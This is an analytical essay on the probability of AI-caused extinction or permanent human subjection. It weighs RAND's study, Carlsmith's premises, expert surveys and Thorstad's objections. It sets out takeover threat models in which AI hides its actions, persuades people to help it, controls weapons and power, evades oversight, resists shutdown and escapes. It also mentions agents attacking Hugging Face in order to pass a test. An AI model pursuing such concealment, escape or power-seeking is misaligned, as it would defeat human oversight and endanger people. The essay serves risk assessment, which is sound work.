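RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone. It does not consider whether an AI would want to, and it does not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it.

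They considered three ways an AI might do it:

- **Nuclear war.** The team thinks this would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Engineered disease.** The team found this a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off to avoid infection.
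- **Deliberate climate change.** Ordinary warming would not be enough, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that has all four, perhaps unintentionally.

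The method is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. That three researchers can't think of a way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons is weak evidence that a superintelligence couldn't. Their findings are a better guide to AIs in Goldstein's middle range of power. Such an AI would also have little reason to kill the survivors once it had defeated every army, unless it wanted everyone dead for some non-military reason. Hunting down people in fishing villages and polar research stations would take effort and make it no safer.

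### Whether permanent defeat would take less

In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that an AI in control of humanity would need no special weapons. It could order some people to kill others, and past genocides show that people can kill on a large scale with simple technology. The AI would also have no reason to hurry, since it might stay in control for billions of years.

The reply is strongest against RAND's assumption that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to. An AI that ruled the world and didn't care about people might slowly take the land and energy they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues fear this could happen even without a war. The reply's comparison with genocide is weaker, because people who commit genocide expect to survive it. People helping to kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop once they understood the plan.

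The Observatory's argument also makes gaining control the decisive step, and two of RAND's four requirements are not needed for that:

| Requirement | For extinction | For permanent subjection |
|---|---|---|
| A goal of killing everyone | Needed, according to RAND | Not needed, since a wish for control is enough |
| Control of physical systems | Needed | Needed, especially weapons, power and communications |
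| Human help and secrecy | Needed until it is too late to stop the AI | Needed at first, but a victorious AI could give orders openly |
| Ability to run without people | Needed | Not needed, since people could do the work |

The last row matters most while machines still depend on people, because an AI could force engineers to work but would destroy itself by killing them. Defeating humanity is also easier than exterminating it, because an AI would have to overcome only the people able to resist it rather than reach everyone.

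But subjection would be a permanent defeat only if it lasted. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of overthrowing their AI rulers, the AIs would have about a 37 per cent chance of holding power for a century, but only about a 0.004 per cent chance of holding it for a thousand years. If the annual chance were 0.1 per cent, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Human tyrannies tend to weaken when the tyrant dies or the army changes sides. AIs that don't age and have machines for soldiers might not have these weaknesses, though they could still fight among themselves. Permanent defeat therefore seems likely to be easier to bring about than extinction, but how much easier depends on how secure AI rule would be.

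### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Nobody can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. Researchers instead break the question into steps and judge how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used six steps, all to be completed by 2070:

1. People can affordably build AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.
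2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such AIs so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the AIs that people use do seek power, with very large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

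Carlsmith gave the first three steps probabilities of 65, 80 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 21 per cent. His overall estimate was about 5 per cent, which implies a chance of roughly one in four for the remaining three steps, given the first three. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He calls the original estimate "highly-unstable" and gives two reasons for caution. The story seems to him a very specific way for the future to go, and stories that specific usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

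Some of his uncertainty was about whether anyone would build such AIs. A reader who now treats the first two steps as certain and keeps his other 2021 numbers would get nearly 10 per cent instead of 5. That figure would still depend on the later steps, and the incidents of 2026 provide much less evidence about those.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number much too low, putting his own above 77 per cent. He objected, among other things, that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, when survival may depend on many things going right. If people needed five safeguards to hold, and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, they would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving. Both ways of dividing up the question can bias the estimate, because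 a longer list of conditions tends to make the final outcome look less likely.

Carlsmith's figure also differs from the probability of a war, because it includes takeovers without any fighting and excludes a war that killed a billion people but ended in human victory.

### Multiplying the six assumptions

We can apply the same method to the six assumptions of the war scenario. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Each is the chance that an assumption holds this century, given that all the assumptions above it hold.

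| Assumption | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have goals that conflict with ours | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| They break human law for those goals | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Enough of them act as one side | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| They can fight but not win at once | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The two sides reach no bargain | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The war threatens humanity's survival or future | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **All six** | **about 0.6%** | **about 2.3%** |

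Raising each guess by 0.1 almost quadruples the result. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of failing to reach a bargain is 0.3 or 0.4, so a calculation like this can't settle whether the risk is nearer one in 200 or one in 40. It is more useful for showing which assumption two people disagree about.

The calculation can also go badly wrong if people forget that the assumptions are linked. Suppose that AI training has an even chance of going well or badly. If it goes badly, each of six steps towards disaster is 90 per cent likely, and if it goes well, each is 10 per cent likely. Overall, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the six together gives about 1.6 per cent. But if training goes badly, all six happen about 53 per cent of the time, so the true chance of disaster is about half that, or 27 per cent, which is some 17 times as high as the first estimate.

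Carlsmith tries to avoid this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but he warns that people struggle to fully imagine that those steps have happened. Links between steps can also lower the overall probability. For instance, an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival is more likely to be able to win at once, which makes a war less likely.

The 0.6 per cent result covers only an existential war, and AI could bring about the same outcome in other ways. In the lower column, the chance that hostile, lawbreaking AIs act as one side is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 per cent. In six out of ten of those cases, their strength is outside the middle range. If they are too weak to fight in half of these cases and strong enough to win at once in the other half, the chance of facing AIs that could win at once is 7.2 per cent, twelve times the figure for an existential war. They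 might not use that power, but the 0.6 per cent excludes these cases entirely, along with any gradual loss of control. Carlsmith likewise says that multiplying his premises gives only a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking for the answer directly, but what they measure depends on the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Its best-known question, quoted in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely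 bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In the group's 2023 survey, the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was about 5 per cent (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

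The question quoted by Manifold doesn't mention war, so a respondent could answer 5 per cent while thinking of a rebellion, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or a permanent dictatorship run by people. The question also gives no time frame. The respondents are experts in building AI, but not necessarily in predicting wars or the collapse of states.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a more precise question. AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

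| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, from any cause, at 15 per cent, so AI would account for most of the danger.

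This question counts deaths regardless of who was fighting whom. It would include a war from which humanity recovered, even though that is not an existential disaster, and exclude a bloodless takeover, which is one of the two existential outcomes. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a much smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

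Experts disagree widely, which a single median does not show. A Forecasting Research Institute study brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, specialists put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Past accuracy does not yet show which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy over the next 75.

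The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on contributions from more than 100 experts. According to Inside Privacy, it says humans could lose control of AI systems if the systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, but that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. Loss of control could lead to a war, but the term also covers cases without one, such as an AI that escapes and quietly earns money.

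RAND researchers examined six ways that AI could cause the next major war. They concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the danger. But they were studying wars between states. Goldstein argues that many of these restraints would be missing between people and AIs, so RAND's conclusion offers little reassurance about a rebellion. None of these surveys and forecasts gives a probability for a war between humans and AIs.

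### Thorstad's case that the risk is overstated

David Thorstad thinks governments give the main argument behind the high estimates more attention than it deserves. He says the argument must show more than that AIs will be misaligned, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues add little to the case, because their result about shutdown depends on treating it as a single state that leads nowhere else. He imagines replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most shufflings favour going there. So either engineers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do. Thorstad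 is quite sympathetic to the view that a sophisticated AI would see Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, which would undermine the counting argument.

His other example is a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values the man places on these outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to shuffle his values, but hardly makes him more dangerous. The danger from an AI likewise depends on how training shapes its values.

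This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as evidence of a high probability, but it is weaker evidence that the probability is low, because it doesn't establish what training does. Thorstad's paper dates from June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That attack makes it harder to argue that badly misdirected goals are mostly a problem of very simple systems, though the agents' goal was only to pass a test.

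Thorstad has a separate argument about how much it is worth spending to prevent extinction. Riley Harris summarises his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, which challenges the claim that making extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of resources. A simple model shows the idea. Suppose that humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever, and that each century it survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is

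0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

If people removed all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the value would rise from 4 to 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5, a gain of one century. If the risk were 1 per cent per century instead, the value would rise from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. A higher risk therefore doesn't make it more valuable to protect this century, because it also shortens the expected future.

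The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk would be worth 200 centuries. People who worry about AI often expect something like this, because they think humanity must get through the arrival of superintelligence only once. An online *Summary* of another of Thorstad's papers says that he broadly assumes we are not living in such a "time of perils". His argument depends heavily on that assumption, which nobody can check yet.

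### Precautions against a small chance

The case for precautions holds even if we count only people alive today. If there were a 0.6 per cent chance that a war would kill all eight billion of them, the expected number of deaths would be 48 million. Cutting that chance by a tenth would save 4.8 million lives on average. Even if the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the same cut would save 48,000. Such a war would also leave no one to learn from the mistake, whereas people can learn from a plane crash or a recession.

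This reasoning has limits. Anyone can invent a disaster with a tiny probability and an enormous death toll, so some evidence must support the probability before it can justify much spending. Thorstad points out that money and attention spent on speculative threats cannot go to poverty, global health or climate change. Precautions can also increase the danger. For example, a government that attacked peaceful AIs because of a 0.6 per cent risk might start a war with them.

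Whether a small risk justifies a precaution depends on what we would give up by taking it. Vermeer argues in Scientific American against shutting down AI development, because people greatly value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He doesn't consider a temporary halt, which would delay the benefits without giving them up, though some people might die waiting for new medicines. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Most of these would be worth doing even if no AI ever rebelled.
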